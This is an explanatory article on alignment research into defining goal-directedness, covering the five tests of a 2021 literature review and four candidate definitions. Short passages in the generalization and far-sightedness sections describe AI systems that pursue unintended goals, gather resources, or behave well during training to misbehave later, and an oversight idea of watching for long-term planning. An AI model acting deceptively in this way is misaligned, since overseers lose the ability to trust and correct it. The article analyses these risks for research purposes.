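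Shimi's *Locality of goals* (2020) examined the goals rather than the directedness. A goal's locality is how far from the system one must look to check whether the system has achieved it. "My sensor reads 23" is very local, "keep this room at 23 °C" is less so, and "nobody in the world dies of cancer" is hardly local at all. Shimi took the idea partly from Dennett's remarks on thermostats. A thermostat wired to different equipment could equally regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train, so its goal concerns only its input, not heat or rooms. The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger had suggested to Shimi that goals can also concern a system's outputs, its internal state or the environment around it.

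Campolo's *Goals and short descriptions* (2020) offers a different way to tell real goals from fake ones. It compares two ways of writing down a policy for a maze. A table that lists one of four moves for each square needs about two bits per square, so a maze with a million squares takes about two million bits unless the table happens to have a pattern. But "reward the exit and penalize every other square slightly", together with a general training procedure, also describes a policy that gets out of the maze, and this description stays the same length for a bigger maze. Campolo thought that when people say something's goal is to get out of mazes, they are giving this kind of short description.

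The reviewers used short descriptions and locality in their test of what counts as a goal, and focus in their test of competence. The behavioral view best fits the explainability test, which draws heavily on Dennett. Generalization comes from an even earlier post, which Shimi wrote in February 2020 after finding a textbook section on habits and goals in psychology. Far-sightedness had no post of its own, although Shimi's account of locality touched on it.

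### From intuitions to tests

In *Literature Review on Goal-Directedness*, Shimi, Campolo and Collman (2021) borrowed the alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy's comparison of intuitions in philosophy to experimental data in science. A definition should agree with intuitions in simple cases, and it may contradict one intuition only if the others solidly support it. The reviewers grouped their reading from inside and outside alignment under five topics, and drew from each topic a test that could count against a proposed definition.

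The reviewers did not claim to share the intuitions behind the five tests. When Shah's newsletter described the five as properties a goal-directed system should have, Shimi asked for a correction, explaining that the tests were meant to force anyone who defines goal-directedness to discuss them. The reviewers also assumed little about goal-directedness itself, except that it comes in levels and that some pairs of systems may have no definite order.

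### What counts as a goal

To pass the first test, a definition must either count only some utility functions as goals or use another kind of goal, such as one made from the system's own concepts.

The main source is Shah's point that every behavior maximizes some utility function. The reviewers looked for disagreement. They found people who disputed what coherence arguments mean or what Shah concluded, but nobody who defended unrestricted utility functions as an account of goals.

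There was less agreement on how to restrict the utility functions. One option was to require simplicity. Shah had suggested that a utility function someone can write into a program must be fairly simple and would usually lead to goal-directed behavior. Fernandez's proposal also implicitly favors simple functions. Hoagy, a forum member, wanted to allow only functions whose expected value the agent can systematically change through its available actions. This would exclude a function that gives 1 whatever happens, because it leaves the agent nothing to achieve.

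Ngo preferred to drop utility functions and describe an agent's goals in the agent's own concepts, including concepts of rules or of its own thoughts. The reviewers thought this would be hard to investigate, since nobody had a good account of what a concept in a neural network is. They were somewhat encouraged by work by Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, who described goals as logical conditions in a language for planning problems. Their program inferred a planner's goal from its actions better than a standard method did, and its inferences were much like those of humans. As a more recent alternative to utility functions, Ngo (2026) proposes in *On Goal-Models* that a goal is the same type of thing as a model of the world, except that it represents how the agent wants the world to be. Ngo calls the idea inchoate, because it isn't clear what a world-model is either.

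The simplicity test works well in Campolo's maze, where "reach the exit" passes and a reward function that assigns patternless values to a million squares fails. Shah's agent that picks actions starting with the letter A is much harder to exclude, because its rule is extremely short. Campolo agreed with Shah that an agent which always takes some action A is not goal-directed, explaining that it does nothing to ensure it can still take A if something goes wrong. Shimi suggested excluding it by locality, since its goal concerns only its own output.

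Locality was hard to define, though. Collman pointed out that "keep this room above 23 degrees" stops being local if someone moves the room to the other side of the continent. A system can also check its goals only through its inputs and memory, so from its own point of view every goal is local. The same worry has a mathematical form. A robot might maximize the probability that a room is warm. It would make exactly the same choices with a utility function that assigns to each combination of sensor readings and actions the probability that the room is warm given that combination, but its goal would then be about its own inputs and outputs. If only behavior matters, as Shimi believed, nothing distinguishes the two goals, and a rule that admits only one of them depends on how we write them down.

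### Explaining a system by its goal

A definition must also provide a way to explain systems by their goals. The more goal-directed a system is, the more accurately this explanation should predict its behavior, and the less work it should take, compared with a purely mechanical explanation.

This comes from Dennett, with support from the physicist Max Tegmark, whose book *Life 3.0* defines goal-oriented behavior as "behavior more easily explained via its effects than via its cause". Tegmark's example is a winning shot in soccer. Newton's laws are the simpler way to explain the ball's motion, but hardly anyone would explain the player's movements by the motion of her atoms when they could say that she wanted to score. The comparison with a mechanical explanation matters because being able to explain something by a goal doesn't show that it is goal-directed, since even the ball's motion could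 be explained by a desire to be in the net.

Laurent Orseau, Simon McGregor McGill and Shane Legg had turned this comparison into a calculation in the paper *Agents and Devices*. They considered two types of explanation for paths through small artificial worlds. A "device" is a function from what has happened so far to the probabilities of the next action, and an "agent" is a learner pursuing some reward. They gave simpler explanations a higher starting probability and then updated on the path. Simplicity can therefore decide between two explanations that fit equally well. Suppose a device and an agent predict a path equally well, but the device takes 20 bits to describe and the agent takes 10. If each extra bit halves the starting probability, the agent is 2^10, or about a thousand, times as likely. The results were intuitive. Running in circles looked like the behavior of a device, heading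 straight for a particular zone looked like that of an agent, and other paths fell in between.

The test works less well for a system that people understand. Shah had granted that a goal lets you predict something about new situations. For example, you can predict that Magnus Carlsen will beat you at chess without predicting his moves. He added that "an agent seeking a goal" is only one of the simplest models available, and that people refine it as they learn more about the system. As they do, the advantage of the goal explanation shrinks, although the system hasn't changed. A system's level of goal-directedness would then fall when somebody reads its source code, which makes the test an odd basis for a theory. This problem is consistent with Rajcic and Søgaard's view that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively.

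Accuracy and economy can also conflict. A commenter on Campolo's post imagined a chess program with a 100-byte routine that recognizes checkmate, 50,000 bytes of training code and a trained network of a billion bytes. The 50,000 bytes completely describe the trained player, in Kolmogorov's sense, because one could rerun the training and then run the network. But they are useless to anyone who needs to predict the next move and can't spend a year on it. The description "It wants to win" takes little effort to use but won't give the move, while running the network will give it every time. The reviewers ask for an advantage in both accuracy and economy but don't say how much accuracy one could give up to save effort.

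Shah commented on a draft that this was a reasonable account of what people mean by goals but probably couldn't reveal much about AI risk. The reviewers replied that human intuitions about goals should be better calibrated for systems of this kind, so stories of disaster involving them deserve more credence. That makes the stories easier to assess, but it doesn't show that such systems are more dangerous. The reviewers acknowledged that systems that are hard to explain could be a risk too.

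### Adapting to change

The third test is that generalization should increase with goal-directedness, "for a suitable definition of generalization" that captures how a system adapts its behavior when its environment changes.

Psychologists have studied something close to goal-directedness for more than fifty years. The reviewers relied on a survey by Ray Dolan and Peter Dayan, *Goals and Habits in the Brain*, which follows the research from rodents to humans to computer models. Habits are automatic and take little effort but are inflexible, while goal-directed control can adapt but takes deliberation and a lot of computation. Humans use both, and the difference shows up mostly when something changes and the habit no longer works, as when someone who has just moved house absent-mindedly drives to the old address.

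Alignment writers agreed with the psychologists that goal-directedness brings generalization, at least in a reasonably competent system. Shah's suggestion in *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* was already about predicting what a system will do in new circumstances, and Ngo had listed flexibility among the marks of a goal-directed agent. Dennett similarly argued that his thermostat, given enough senses, will detect when someone puts it in a new environment and adjust. The reviewers found no one who denied the link between goal-directedness and generalization in such systems.

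The reversed game of tic-tac-toe is ideal for this test because the minimax player adapts to the new rules and the table player doesn't. Computer scientists make a related distinction between model-based learners, which plan with a model of their world, and model-free learners, which learn directly what to do. Shimi's February 2020 post asked whether goal-directed systems are simply the model-based ones. Shah replied that the Dota player OpenAI Five was model-free and still seemed fairly goal-directed, as did AlphaZero with its search turned off. So a system can work by habit and still be flexible enough to seem to have a goal.

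The test is harder to apply to a system that adapts very well in pursuit of a goal its designers never intended. The reviewers knew of this possibility from *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), in which Hubinger and colleagues warned about mesa-optimizers. The test rightly gives such a system a high score, because the score doesn't depend on which goal the system has. But an observer can't tell how well a system generalizes without knowing its goal, and the same behavior looks like a failure to generalize when judged by the designers' goal. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) studied over a hundred sequences of training tasks and tested the resulting agents in more than 250 unfamiliar environments. Salient features strongly influenced what the agents pursued there, and goals from early in training could persist and shape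 later ones. An observer has to know the training history of such agents to guess which goal to score them against.

### Looking far ahead

According to the fourth test, the timescale of a system's goals should increase with its goal-directedness.

The reviewers said that the far-sightedness test comes almost entirely from alignment writing. Psychologists and Dennett do not require far-sighted goals, and would call a system goal-directed even if it cared only about the next minute. In alignment, Ngo asks for sensitivity to effects over large distances and long periods. Shah's list of designs without goals includes agents that care only about what their supervisor wants in the short term. Eric Drexler, who proposed replacing a single powerful agent with many AI services, distinguished the services from goal-directed systems partly because the services have only enough resources to consider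 short-term consequences.

The reviewers suspected that the emphasis comes from the dangers these writers had in mind. A system that gathers resources for later use, or behaves well during training so that it can misbehave afterwards, must care about something beyond the present. A third danger is Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what people care about once something optimizes it hard. This threatens humanity only if enormous optimization pressure builds up over a long time. Shimi had suggested in November 2020 that if deceptive systems have to plan ahead, an overseer could look for long-term planning, which may be easier to detect than deception.

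The test gives a sensible answer about Shah's assistant, which plans one day at a time. The assistant counts as less goal-directed than an otherwise similar system that plans for decades, and it is hopefully less likely to start acquiring power. A chess program is a harder case because its objective doesn't extend past the end of the game, yet it is most people's first example of a machine with a goal. One could reply that the program is goal-directed and would be more so if its objective covered future games too, but this seems to describe how worried we should be about it rather than how goal-directed it is.

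"Timescale" is also ambiguous. In *Locality of goals*, Shimi had considered someone who wants, at every moment for the rest of time, to have an ice cream within four hours of that moment. This goal lasts forever, but checking it never requires looking more than four hours away. A robot that wants to maximize its twitches over the next two seconds has a goal that is short in both respects. The test doesn't specify whether greater goal-directedness requires looking further ahead or having a goal that lasts longer. Shimi's *Behavioral Sufficient Statistics for Goal-Directedness* (March 2021) builds on the review's other intuitions about how a system pursues a goal but leaves out far-sightedness.

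### Trying and succeeding

The last test divides competence into two parts. *Ideal accomplishment* is how far a system can get towards its goal, and *efficiency* is how fast it moves there. A definition of goal-directedness should require only minimal ideal accomplishment, but efficiency should increase with goal-directedness. In chess, ideal accomplishment is the ability to win against a range of opponents. The reviewers treat the number of moves a player takes and how close the games were as signs of efficiency.

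The first half continues from Shimi's *Focus*. An observer can't guess the goal of a system that plays badly enough, so behavioral definitions require a minimum of ability. Above that minimum, Dennett would attribute the difference between a good and a bad chess player to their beliefs and regard both as trying to win. Structural definitions don't require the minimum, because a system can have a goal internally without ever showing it in its behavior.

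Zhi-Xuan and colleagues gave evidence that this is workable. Their program could infer goals from planners that ran out of time to think, went the wrong way or failed. Zhi-Xuan had told Shimi about the paper in a comment under *Focus*, noting that it separates how well an agent searches from how much it searches. Shimi added it to the reading list, and the review cited it in support of three tests.

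For the second half, the reviewers again appealed to the intentional stance. The stance assumes rationality, so a system it describes well will move towards its goal as efficiently as its beliefs allow. Structural definitions don't mention efficiency, but most involve optimization, which approximates rationality.

The two halves are hard to separate. A beginner at chess takes more moves than a master and has closer games, so by the reviewers' signs the beginner is less efficient and hence less goal-directed, which *Focus* denied. One solution is to judge efficiency by what the player believes. A beginner who takes a pawn without seeing the trap is then making an efficient move towards victory, given her beliefs about the board. But an observer who can freely choose which beliefs to attribute to her can make nearly any move look efficient, so this solution needs some independent evidence of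 what she believes.

The reviewers offer the *quantilizer*, a design by the researcher Jessica Taylor, as a hard case. A quantilizer starts with a base distribution, which gives the probability of each action before any optimization, and samples from the best few percent of it. Suppose the controller of a paper clip factory has 10,000 equally likely plans, ranked by how many paper clips they would produce. A maximizer takes the first plan, while a 1% quantilizer picks one of the best hundred at random. If the top plan turns the whole planet into paper clips, the maximizer is certain to choose it and the quantilizer has a 1% chance of doing so. In general, sampling from the best fraction *q* can't make any outcome more than 1/*q* times as likely as it was under the base distribution. A disaster that had a one-in-a-million chance under the base distribution therefore has at most a one-in-10,000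 chance under the 1% quantilizer.

If all of the hundred best plans keep the factory running well, the quantilizer achieves its goal but loses some efficiency. Is it less goal-directed than the maximizer? Campolo had said in 2020 that the two have more or less the same goal, but that the quantilizer has less "directedness" because it trades performance for safety. On that view, the quantilizer passes the test. The reviewers also considered the opposite view, that a machine which reliably runs a paper clip factory is pursuing its goal as much as any other, and that extreme efficiency affects how dangerous a machine is, not whether it has a goal. They left the question open. Campolo's answer seems better if the purpose of the concept is to predict danger, but then the test is based on an assumption about something a definition was supposed to help people find out.

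### Where the tests overlap and conflict

The first two tests largely overlap. As Fernandez argued about the twitching robot, a utility function that encodes an entire behavior explains it no better than a mechanical account does. A definition that passes the explainability test will therefore exclude most trivial goals without further restriction. It also excludes the letter-A rule, since "wants actions that start with A" and "outputs actions that start with A" are the same explanation in different words. Under the intentional stance, explainability also increases with efficiency, because the more efficiently a system pursues a goal, the better the goal predicts what it does.

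Generalization and ideal accomplishment nearly contradict each other. The reviewers describe ideal accomplishment as being able to accomplish a goal in many contexts, and they want only a minimum of it. But they also describe generalization as adapting to many contexts, and they want to increase that. In a footnote, they explain that generalization is the ability to adapt and ideal accomplishment is the ability to win. These abilities do differ. A child playing tic-tac-toe who hears that three in a row now loses will change her moves at once, but may well lose anyway. Still, a formula for measuring one will tend to measure the other too, because the easiest way to tell whether a system has adapted is to see whether it still succeeds.

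A system can be efficient without generalizing well. Joe Carlsmith's *"Clean" vs. "messy" goal-directedness* (2023) describes a bond trader whose rules of thumb beat explicit reasoning about profit but misfire in other settings. The trader would do better than an explicit reasoner on the efficiency test on the trading floor, but worse on the generalization test. Far-sightedness can also conflict with efficiency, if efficiency means speed, since a chess player who sacrifices her queen to win ten moves later seems for a while to be moving away from her goal. Far-sightedness can undermine explainability too, because a system that behaves well for years while waiting for an opportunity is easy to explain, wrongly, by the goal it is pretending to have.

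This does not make the tests inconsistent, because the reviewers never assumed a single scale of goal-directedness. The rule-of-thumb trader and the explicit reasoner may be incomparable. But it limits what the tests can do, since two definitions can pass all five and still rank the same two systems in opposite orders.

### Optimization and agency

If goal-directedness were just another name for optimization or agency, nobody would need a separate definition. The 2021 review therefore compares it with both.

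Optimization has at least two meanings in this literature. *Internal search* means going through possibilities to find the best one by some standard, as the minimax player does. An *optimizing system*, in Alex Flint's sense, robustly pushes the state of the world, or part of it, into a small set of target states, whether or not it searches through anything. A growing tree is one example. Another is a computer finding the square root of 2 by gradient descent, which repeatedly moves a guess in whichever direction reduces the error. Minimizing (x² − 2)² in this way takes a guess of 1 to 1.4, then to about 1.42 and 1.41, and if something disturbs the guess, later steps move it back.

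Writers who favor structural definitions, such as Hubinger and Ngo, treat goal-directed systems as a subset of the systems that search internally. Dennett would count a thermostat as goal-directed, though it doesn't search. The reviewers concluded that treating either category as a subset of the other means rejecting half of the literature.

Flint's definition doesn't match the five tests either, although it seems more promising because Flint explicitly counted goal-directed agents as a subset of optimizing systems. An optimizing system has to succeed, but the fifth test allows a goal-directed system to fail most of the time. Some optimizing systems also seem to fail the tests, since the reviewers thought that the tree and the square-root program hardly satisfy all five. They didn't say which ones the program fails, but two seem clear. Its mechanical explanation is a single line of arithmetic,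 and explaining it by a goal can't improve on that. The program will also go on finding the square root of 2 if its user starts needing the square root of 3.

| System | Searches internally? | Optimizing system? | Goal-directed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | No | Probably, together with its room | Yes for Dennett, no on most structural definitions |
| Growing tree | No | Yes | Hardly meets all five tests |
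| Gradient descent finding √2 | Yes | Yes | Hardly meets all five tests |
| Chess program that searches but usually loses | Yes | No | Yes, if it plays well enough to show what it wants |

The reviewers acknowledged that the literature was far from a consensus on a hierarchy. They could report only that most authors agree goal-directedness isn't *just* optimization.

For agency, the 2021 literature review relied mainly on Xabier Barandiaran, Ezequiel Di Paolo and Marieke Rohde, who proposed three requirements after surveying definitions from several sciences. An agent must distinguish itself from its surroundings, actively regulate its exchanges with them, and do so according to a norm by which it can succeed or fail. Only the third requirement has much to do with goals. A primitive cell-like organism that maintains itself meets all three. A person with an involuntary tremor doesn't, because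 the tremor can't succeed or fail at anything.

Barandiaran and colleagues add that a norm imposed from outside, such as optimizing an externally fixed function, doesn't make a system an agent. That would exclude many AI systems, including some that alignment researchers most want to call goal-directed. Barandiaran and Rama's later *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness* again grounds goals in how a living system maintains itself. AI researchers tend to use "agent" much more loosely. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard textbook describes several types of agent, only some of which have goals, while Ngo uses "agency" and "goal-directedness" interchangeably. When a commenter on *Focus* insisted that a real agent must know what it is trying to do, Shimi agreed that this was probably true of agents but denied that a system must know its goal to be directed towards it.

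Dennett grants a thermostat a few simple beliefs and desires, but it does nothing to maintain itself and someone else sets its temperature, so it is not an agent by Barandiaran's standard. A tree maintains itself and can fail to do so, which makes it a much better candidate for agency, though it does poorly on the five tests. Groups complicate the comparison because Ngo thought that a collective could be more agentic than any of its members. The reviewers found a significant but imperfect overlap between agency and goal-directedness, and continued with goal-directedness because it looked more tractable.

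## How the review marked four definitions

Shimi, Campolo and Collman applied their five tests to four existing definitions: Dennett's intentional stance, a formal version of it, Richard Ngo's list of six criteria, and a formula by the alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy. They gave comments rather than scores, and concluded that the formal version and Kosoy's formula were the most promising.

### Dennett's intentional stance

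On Dennett's account, a system has goals if treating it as a rational agent is a reliable way to predict it. Dennett (1981) explained how to do this in *True Believers*. You work out what the system ought to believe, given its situation and purpose, and what it ought to want, and then predict that it will act on those beliefs to get those things. You start by assuming perfect rationality and lower your expectations as needed. Dennett applied the method to people, and also to clams and apple trees, describing clams as keeping their grip until convinced that danger has passed and apple trees as cautious about concluding that it is spring. But the predictions have to come true. Dennett wrote that if horoscopes reliably predicted what some people did, we could call those people astrological systems, but as far as anyone knows there aren't any.

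The reviewers thought the stance did well on three tests. It passes explainability by definition. It passes generalization because Dennett expected that a system with rich enough senses would notice changes and adapt to them. On competence, a system needs only enough ability to make the stance useful, and the more efficiently it acts, the closer it comes to the rationality Dennett assumes. Dennett gave far-sightedness no special role, which did not surprise the reviewers, since he wrote from outside the alignment field.

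The review calls Dennett's account of the nature of goals disappointing and describes it as just the everyday idea of a desire. That is a little harsh, because *True Believers* gives rules for attributing desires. An observer starts with basic ones such as survival, food and comfort, then adds whatever the system believes is good for it or is a means to something else it wants. A bizarre desire, such as wanting to pick actions that start with the letter A, needs a special story to support it. But these rules rely on knowing what a creature ought to want. With a trained AI system, the obvious guess is whatever its designers trained it to do, so an observer would at first assume that the key-collecting agent wanted to open chests.

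The reviewers' main complaint was that the stance isn't formal, a problem none of the five tests covers. A system is supposed to be goal-directed if the stance explains it "better", but that could mean with less computation, with greater accuracy, or with some mixture of the two. It is also unclear how many wrong predictions are too many. The vagueness matters because people adopt the stance so easily. Users quickly became attached to ELIZA, an early chatbot that imitated a therapist just by spotting keywords and turning their statements into questions. The reviewers also mentioned some evidence in the other direction, a study by Marchesi and colleagues in which people explaining a humanoid robot's actions slightly favored the design stance.

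*Grokking the Intentional Stance* (2021), a close reading of Dennett, suggests that a formula could not remove all of this vagueness. Dennett imagined Martians who could predict human society particle by particle, and so would never need to think of anyone as having beliefs, though they would miss a real pattern. On this reading, how well the stance works for a given observer is an objective fact, but whether something is an agent independent of any observer is not. A formal version would then have to specify an observer as well as a system.

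### Utility maximization as the most efficient description

*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, by Ronny Fernandez, gives the formal version, in which a system is goal-directed if the shortest program that predicts its behavior models the system as an expected utility maximizer. Fernandez distinguished two ways such a model can be efficient. It can save computation, even if it makes some errors, or it can compress the behavior into a shorter program, however long that program takes to run.

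The reviewers treated this as a small change to Dennett's proposal and didn't repeat all five tests. Their main comment was about goals, which are utility functions in this version. They thought the proposal excludes trivial utility functions, which explain a system no better than a mechanical account does. This implicitly requires the function to be simple, and nobody had worked out how to express that requirement. Elsewhere in the review, they noted that efficiency increases with goal-directedness on this proposal, as it does on Dennett's.

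Shah's newsletter rated this version more highly, reporting that it does well on all five tests. It also said the informal stance restricts goals, because many functions are too complicated to be better explanations of anything. That seems right, and the reviewers had made the same point when discussing explainability. If the need for a better explanation limits which utility functions count for Fernandez, it should also limit which desires count for Dennett.

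### Agents and devices on a grid

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) had already quantified this kind of comparison. Its devices react to what has happened so far, while its agents pursue a utility function. An agent usually takes the best action, but at each step it has probability ε of doing something else.

The observer starts with a 50% probability for each type and watches what the system does. *D* is the average probability of the observed actions under the devices, weighted by each device's initial plausibility, and *A* is the same average for the agents. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the system is an agent is *A*/(*A* + *D*). If the observed actions are nine times as likely under the agents as under the devices, this probability is 90%.

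The experimenters tried this on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four colored balloons. A device could react only to its last move and to what was in front of it (a wall, an empty cell or one of the balloons). That makes 4 × 6 = 24 situations. With four possible moves in each, there are 4^24, or about 280 trillion, devices that always react the same way to the same situation. An agent could have only four goals, one for each balloon. The experimenters chose the triangle's path and calculated whether the device or the agent explanation fit it better. The odds below follow from the likelihoods they reported.

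| Path | Better explanation | Approximate odds |
|---|---|---|
| Circling for 25 steps | Device | Over 200 million to 1 |
| Turning whenever it meets a wall | Device | Over 10 million to 1 |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | Agent | 900 to 1 |
| To the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | Agent | 100,000 to 1 |
| Changing course for the green balloon partway | Agent, if goals can change | 700 trillion to 1 |
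| 100 random steps | Device | 12 to 1 |

These answers are mostly what people would expect, but they depend heavily on which explanations the observer considers. For the path that changes course, Orseau and colleagues let agents switch goals, with a probability of 1/(*t* + 1) at step *t*. If agents had to keep the same goal throughout, the calculation would favor the device explanation by about a trillion to one. For the wall-following path, one might say that the triangle wants to avoid walls, but that goal wasn't on the list, so the calculation shows only that the triangle wasn't heading for a balloon. The "device" verdict for the random path means very little, because the observer couldn't answer "neither", and guessing each of the four moves with equal probability would have predicted that path slightly better than either explanation did.

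The odds also don't measure *how* goal-directed a system is. The triangle that wandered for 66 steps gets much higher odds of being an agent than the one that went straight to its balloon. The comparison isn't exact because the paths lead to different balloons, but a long path that is hard to explain otherwise provides more evidence. Treating the probability as a degree of goal-directedness would therefore sometimes give less efficient systems higher scores, which is the opposite of what the competence test requires. The estimate of ε is a better measure, since it reflects how often the system fails to take the best action for its goal. For the random path, the best-fitting value was about 0.6.

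Orseau and colleagues discussed whether the observer could avoid these handmade lists by considering every device that a computer program could describe, with more weight on shorter programs. The difficulty they found is that some of those programs work out the best action for a goal and take it. Any agent can therefore also be described as a device, and the description is longer only by the fixed length of the instructions for working out the best action. This limits how much better the agent explanation can ever be than the device explanation, and it affects Fernandez's shortest-program criterion too.

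One solution is to penalize devices for computing time as well as length, so that a device that plans internally gets a larger penalty. But agents' planning is still not penalized, so now everything may look like an agent. Orseau and colleagues suggested compensating with a handicap for agents, such as counting the length of the utility function twice. The answer then depends partly on the size of the handicap, which the observer has to choose. Fernandez's proposal therefore needs a penalty for computation as well as the measure of simplicity that the reviewers had noted.

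### Ngo's six criteria

Ngo's definition in *AGI safety from first principles* concerns how a system works inside. It has six criteria, each a matter of degree:

- **Self-awareness:** the system understands that it is part of the world and that its behavior affects the world.
- **Planning:** it considers a wide range of possible sequences of behavior, including long ones.
- **Consequentialism:** it chooses between those plans by the value of their outcomes.
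- **Scale:** its choice is sensitive to effects over large distances and long periods.
- **Coherence:** it is internally unified in carrying out the plan it judges best.
- **Flexibility:** it adapts its plans as circumstances change instead of repeating old patterns.

Under Ngo's definition, a chess program that searches through possible moves does very well on planning and consequentialism, and fairly well on coherence. It is flexible only in response to changes on the board. It has no self-awareness, and its goals don't extend beyond the game. It is therefore goal-directed in some respects but not in others, which seems more informative than a single number.

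Ngo's definition was the only one of the four to clearly pass the far-sightedness test, since scale is one of its criteria. The reviewers also passed it on generalization, because a reasonably competent system that makes and adapts plans has everything it needs to cope with change. On competence, the definition sets no minimum level of success because it is structural, and the reviewers expected efficiency to follow from planning, consequentialism and flexibility. They were less sure about goals, because Ngo's concept-based goals are a definite proposal but hard to evaluate.

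The reviewers' mark for explainability is odd. They were satisfied because planning and consequentialism amount to an internal search, so an observer can predict the system from its mechanism as well as from its goal. But the test is whether explaining the system by its goal has an *advantage* over explaining it mechanically, and knowing more about the mechanism reduces that advantage. The only real problem they named was that the definition focuses on how goal-directedness emerges and is less helpful for predicting behavior than Dennett's stance. That sounds like a complaint about explainability, though they had just passed the definition on that test. Ngo replied in the comments that how goal-directedness emerges is the more important question.

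The reviewers were also surprised to see self-awareness treated as a condition of goal-directedness. Nothing else they had read did this, so they didn't turn it into a test. They left open whether it is necessary.

### Kosoy's goal-directed intelligence

Kosoy asked whether one can tell from a policy alone if a system is goal-directed. Her formula involves a utility function and a *prior*, meaning the probabilities an agent gives to possible worlds before observing anything.

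She began with two simpler ideas that don't work. One is to call a policy goal-directed if it is optimal for some utility function and some prior. Every policy meets this condition, both for the reason Shah gave and because the prior can include a belief that departing from the policy leads to disaster. The other idea is to require the policy to be much more complex than the utility function and prior together. This excludes too much, since "the best policy for this utility function and this prior" is itself a short description of the policy.

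Kosoy first tried to solve this by counting computing time and memory as well as length, so that a policy could get credit for difficult computation. She later found a version that needs only length, which the reviewers used. It penalizes a prior by its distance from the *Solomonoff prior*, written ζ₀, which covers every world that a program could generate and gives more weight to shorter programs. No program can compute ζ₀ exactly, so a prior close to it can have a low penalty even though nobody can feed it into a program that prints the best policy.

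A policy π has goal-directed intelligence of at least *g* if there are a prior ζ and a utility function *U* such that the following holds for every policy π′:

```
If   E[U] under ζ and π′  ≥  E[U] under ζ and π,
then K(π′)  ≥  D(ζ₀‖ζ) + K(U) + g
```

Here E[*U*] is expected utility and K is Kolmogorov complexity. D(ζ₀‖ζ) is the penalty on the prior, a version of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The penalty is infinite if ζ gives zero probability to something that has positive probability under ζ₀, so the agent can't be dogmatic. It can still strongly favor one theory. If it gives a weight of 1/2^50 to the Solomonoff prior and the rest to that theory, the penalty is at most 50 bits.

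There must be some goal for which every policy that does at least as well is at least *g* bits more complex than the goal. Suppose the prior takes 50 bits, the utility function 100 and the agent's policy 500, and no simpler policy does as well. Then *g* is 500 − 50 − 100 = 350. If someone finds a 300-bit policy that does just as well, *g* falls to 150, so needless complexity in the agent's policy doesn't raise *g*. Real comparisons would need much bigger numbers, because changing the programming language can shift *g* by a constant.

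A commenter objected that one can always write a utility function that gives a reward only if the agent has followed its policy exactly. Kosoy replied that such a function is about as complex as the policy. In the example, the function would take about 500 bits instead of 100, and *g* would be no higher than zero. The twitching robot's utility function fails for the same reason.

The reviewers noted that goals are now pairs of a utility function and a prior, but didn't say whether this passes their test. Kosoy's answer to the commenter suggests that it does, because contrived utility functions score nothing. The definition doesn't cover far-sightedness, since it includes nothing about long-term consequences. In Kosoy's setup, an agent's utility function includes the rate at which it discounts the future, so an agent that cares only about the next minute could in principle score as high as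 one that plans for centuries.

For efficiency, the reviewers had Kosoy's proof that, of two policies with the same goal, the one with the higher *g* has the higher expected utility. For example, if the goal takes 150 bits in total to specify, and policy A has a *g* of 350 and policy B has a *g* of 200, then A has the higher expected utility.

1. Since A's *g* is 350, any policy that does at least as well as A has a complexity of at least 150 + 350 = 500 bits.
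2. Since B's *g* is below 350, some policy P does at least as well as B with a complexity of less than 500 bits.
3. P is too simple to do as well as A, so it does worse than A.
4. B does no better than P, so B does worse than A too.

The proof works for any numbers, and the reviewers said the definition fits their competence test completely. They also relied on the proof for generalization, by treating good generalization as high expected utility for a fixed goal, so two of the definition's marks rest on one result. The result also means that, for a fixed goal, *g* depends only on how well a policy does. A stronger Go player can never have a lower *g* for winning than a weaker one, which seems to conflict with Shimi's earlier view that AlphaGo was no less directed at winning than AlphaZero. The reviewers could pass the definition because they counted closeness to the best possible expected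 utility as efficiency. It would be just as natural to count it as ideal accomplishment, which was supposed to matter only up to a minimum.

The reviewers were less satisfied on explainability. An infinite *g* would mean that no computable policy does as well, so the policy is optimal and its goal explains it as well as possible. But only uncomputable policies can have an infinite *g*, so no actual machine has one. When *g* is finite, the formula sets only a lower limit on the policy's complexity. The reviewers had expected a policy that is easy to explain by its goal to be simple, but they pointed out that nothing stops its complexity from growing with *g*.

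This looks like a mistake about what the test requires. Explainability compares a goal explanation with a mechanical one. In the example, the goal takes 150 bits by Kosoy's accounting and the policy takes 500, so *g* is exactly how much shorter the goal explanation is. That difference can be large only if the policy is complex. The definition falls short on accuracy instead, because a policy with a finite *g* may not be optimal, and then knowing its goal doesn't tell you exactly what it will do. More than one goal may also fit the policy. Kosoy conjectured that a high enough *g* would nearly determine a policy's goal, but later said that her formal statement of this was probably false, though another version might work.

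Because *g* depends only on the policy, it is the same for the minimax player in *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* and a table with the right moves for every version of the rules. It is small for both because *g* can't exceed the policy's complexity, and a short program can work out perfect play. Perfect chess also has a small *g*, since a short program could work it out by brute force given an enormous amount of time. Kosoy's version that penalizes time and memory use would give credit for playing well without that much computation, but the reviewers didn't mark it.

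### Whether the tests decided the ranking

The table summarizes the reviewers' comments, with a cell left empty where they made none.

| Definition | Goals | Explainability | Generalization | Far-sightedness | Competence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intentional stance | Disappointing | Strong | Good | Not discussed by Dennett | Good |
| Formal version of the stance | Passes if the utility function must be simple | | | | Efficiency passes, in a passing remark |
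| Ngo's six criteria | Definite, but hard to evaluate | Satisfying | Good | Explicitly required | Good |
| Kosoy's goal-directed intelligence | A utility function and a prior | Clear only for infinite *g* | Good | Not mentioned | Fits completely |

Going by these comments, Ngo's criteria should have come first, since they did well on four tests and were only hard to evaluate on the fifth. Neither of the two definitions that the reviewers found most promising received a pass on far-sightedness, and one of them had barely been marked. The informal stance also has more good marks than its formal version, though the reviewers admitted that it may have scored well partly because Dennett's book made up so much of the literature from which they had drawn the tests.

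So something other than the tests decided the ranking. It may have been formality, or a preference for behavioral definitions over structural ones. The reviewers called the lack of a formal statement the main problem with Dennett's stance, and they introduced Kosoy's definition as the only completely formal one. But both of their favorites are also behavioral, while Ngo's criteria are structural, and they objected that Ngo's criteria give less help in predicting behavior. None of the four definitions was both formal and structural, so it is hard to tell which preference mattered more.

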